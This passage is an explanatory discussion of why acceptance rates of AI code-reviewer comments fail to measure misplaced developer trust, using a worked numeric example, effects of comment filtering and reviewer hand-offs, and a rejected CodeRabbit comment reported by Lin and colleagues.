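The acceptance rate alone doesn't show how well developers judge an AI reviewer's comments. Suppose the AI posts 100 comments, of which 40 are correct. One developer accepts 36 of the correct comments and none of the wrong ones. Another accepts comments roughly at random, taking 14 correct ones and 22 wrong ones. Both have an acceptance rate of 36%, but the second has made up to 22 unnecessary or harmful changes to the code. To measure misplaced trust, researchers would need to know which comments were correct and count how many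 of the wrong ones developers accepted.

The acceptance rate also depends on which comments the tool filters out. If a company stops its AI reviewer from posting weak comments, developers will accept a larger share of the rest, even if they trust the tool no more than before. A rate close to 100% could mean that developers blindly trust a poor tool, but careful developers could also accept nearly every comment from an excellent one.

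Another difficulty is that the author of a change is often the person who acts on the AI comments. An author may carefully check ten comments and reject seven. The colleague who reviews the change afterwards sees ten resolved conversations and could reasonably conclude that somebody has already checked the code. The colleague would then review it less carefully, but the records would show only a low acceptance rate for the AI comments.

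Rejecting AI comments could lead human reviewers to search more or less for other problems themselves. After dismissing three false alarms, a reviewer may decide that the tool is unreliable and read the whole change. But the reviewer may also have used the available time checking those three places, and feel that the change has been properly reviewed.

One rejected CodeRabbit comment reproduced by Lin and colleagues warned that a web page would keep loading results forever. The developer replied that the server decides whether there is another page to load, so the loop would stop. Writing that reply required knowing how the code and the server work together, which CodeRabbit's comment had not fully taken into account. But we can't tell from the reply whether the developer also checked the rest of the file.
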